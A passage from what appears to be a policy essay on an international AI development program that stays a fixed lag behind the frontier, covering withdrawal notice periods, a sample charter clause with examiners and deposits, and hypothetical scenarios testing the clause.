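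Members that want to leave should give notice. Finke suggests four months, based on how quickly an outsider could build a data centre and threaten the signatories' lead. He notes that 72% of 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer periods. In a follower program, notice protects the leaders, who need time to respond, so a year would be better. Notice gives little protection if members can prepare in the meantime, as Japan's designers did when they began work on *Yamato* before the naval limits expired. Even a clear notice period may not prevent a dispute, and the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

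### A sample clause

A charter could combine several of these devices in one clause:

> The laboratory may not train a system that outperforms the best system that any developer in any country had released twelve months earlier. Outside examiners run the tests and publish the results without asking the members. Members may shorten the twelve-month lag only by a unanimous vote, which takes effect a year later. Until then, they may not obtain chips or start training in preparation for the shorter lag. A member that leaves must give a year's notice and stays bound during that year. If most members lose access to the leading systems for 90 days, and they can obtain no open-weight model less than twelve months behind, an independent panel may shorten the lag to six months. The longer lag applies again 90 days after access returns. Neither a rival's progress nor a member's refusal of reasonable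 terms counts as a loss of access. If the limit stops rising because developers keep their best systems private, the permitted time horizon doubles every six months. Developers can prevent this by letting the examiners test those systems or by proving that they have paused. Each member leaves a deposit with an outside trustee and loses it if it breaks this clause. A member that leaves because of another member's breach gets its deposit back.

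Suppose on 1 March 2029 the United States bars foreigners from using any leading American AI system but still allows sales at home. For the first 90 days, the limit stays the same, and ministries rely on stored models and the program's own models. An order as short as the one in June 2026 would end long before the panel met.

At the end of May, the panel reviews open-weight models. If a Chinese company still publishes models three months behind the frontier, the panel must refuse to shorten the lag. Defence ministries that will not use Chinese models would be angry, with some justification. The founders could count only models that members trust, but then a government could create an emergency by declaring that it trusted none.

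If open releases have stopped as well, the panel shortens the lag to six months. At METR's doubling rate, the program is then allowed to build a system with about a third of the frontier's time horizon instead of a tenth, but it needs enough chips to do so. A program with the European initiative's allowance might already be far below its existing limit, in which case a higher one would not help. A program with a large fleet of chips could use the higher limit, but rivals would have found it harder to trust from the start.

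Now suppose there is no cutoff, and an American company finds a method that increases its models' time horizon tenfold within a month. It sells the new system worldwide. The program's permitted horizon falls from a tenth of the frontier's to a hundredth, and the panel can do nothing because members can buy the better system. The limit also rises tenfold twelve months later.

The limit could constrain the program for the first time during the year in between. If the method leaked and needed little computation, a laboratory that had always been too small to reach the frontier might be able to copy it. Its researchers would know how, its director would fear losing them, and several governments would ask why they were waiting. The unanimity rule and the year's delay would probably hold if the new system were mainly better at office work.

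These commitments would probably not hold if the company kept the system private and members believed that it gave the US government, or China, a decisive military advantage. The clause would let the permitted horizon rise on its fixed schedule only after the limit had stopped rising, which could take a year. Rather than wait, a frightened government would move researchers to a national site and give up its deposit, which might by then look as trivial as Patell and Guest warn. The remaining members would still be bound, and the examiners could tell other countries that researchers had left and chips had changed hands.
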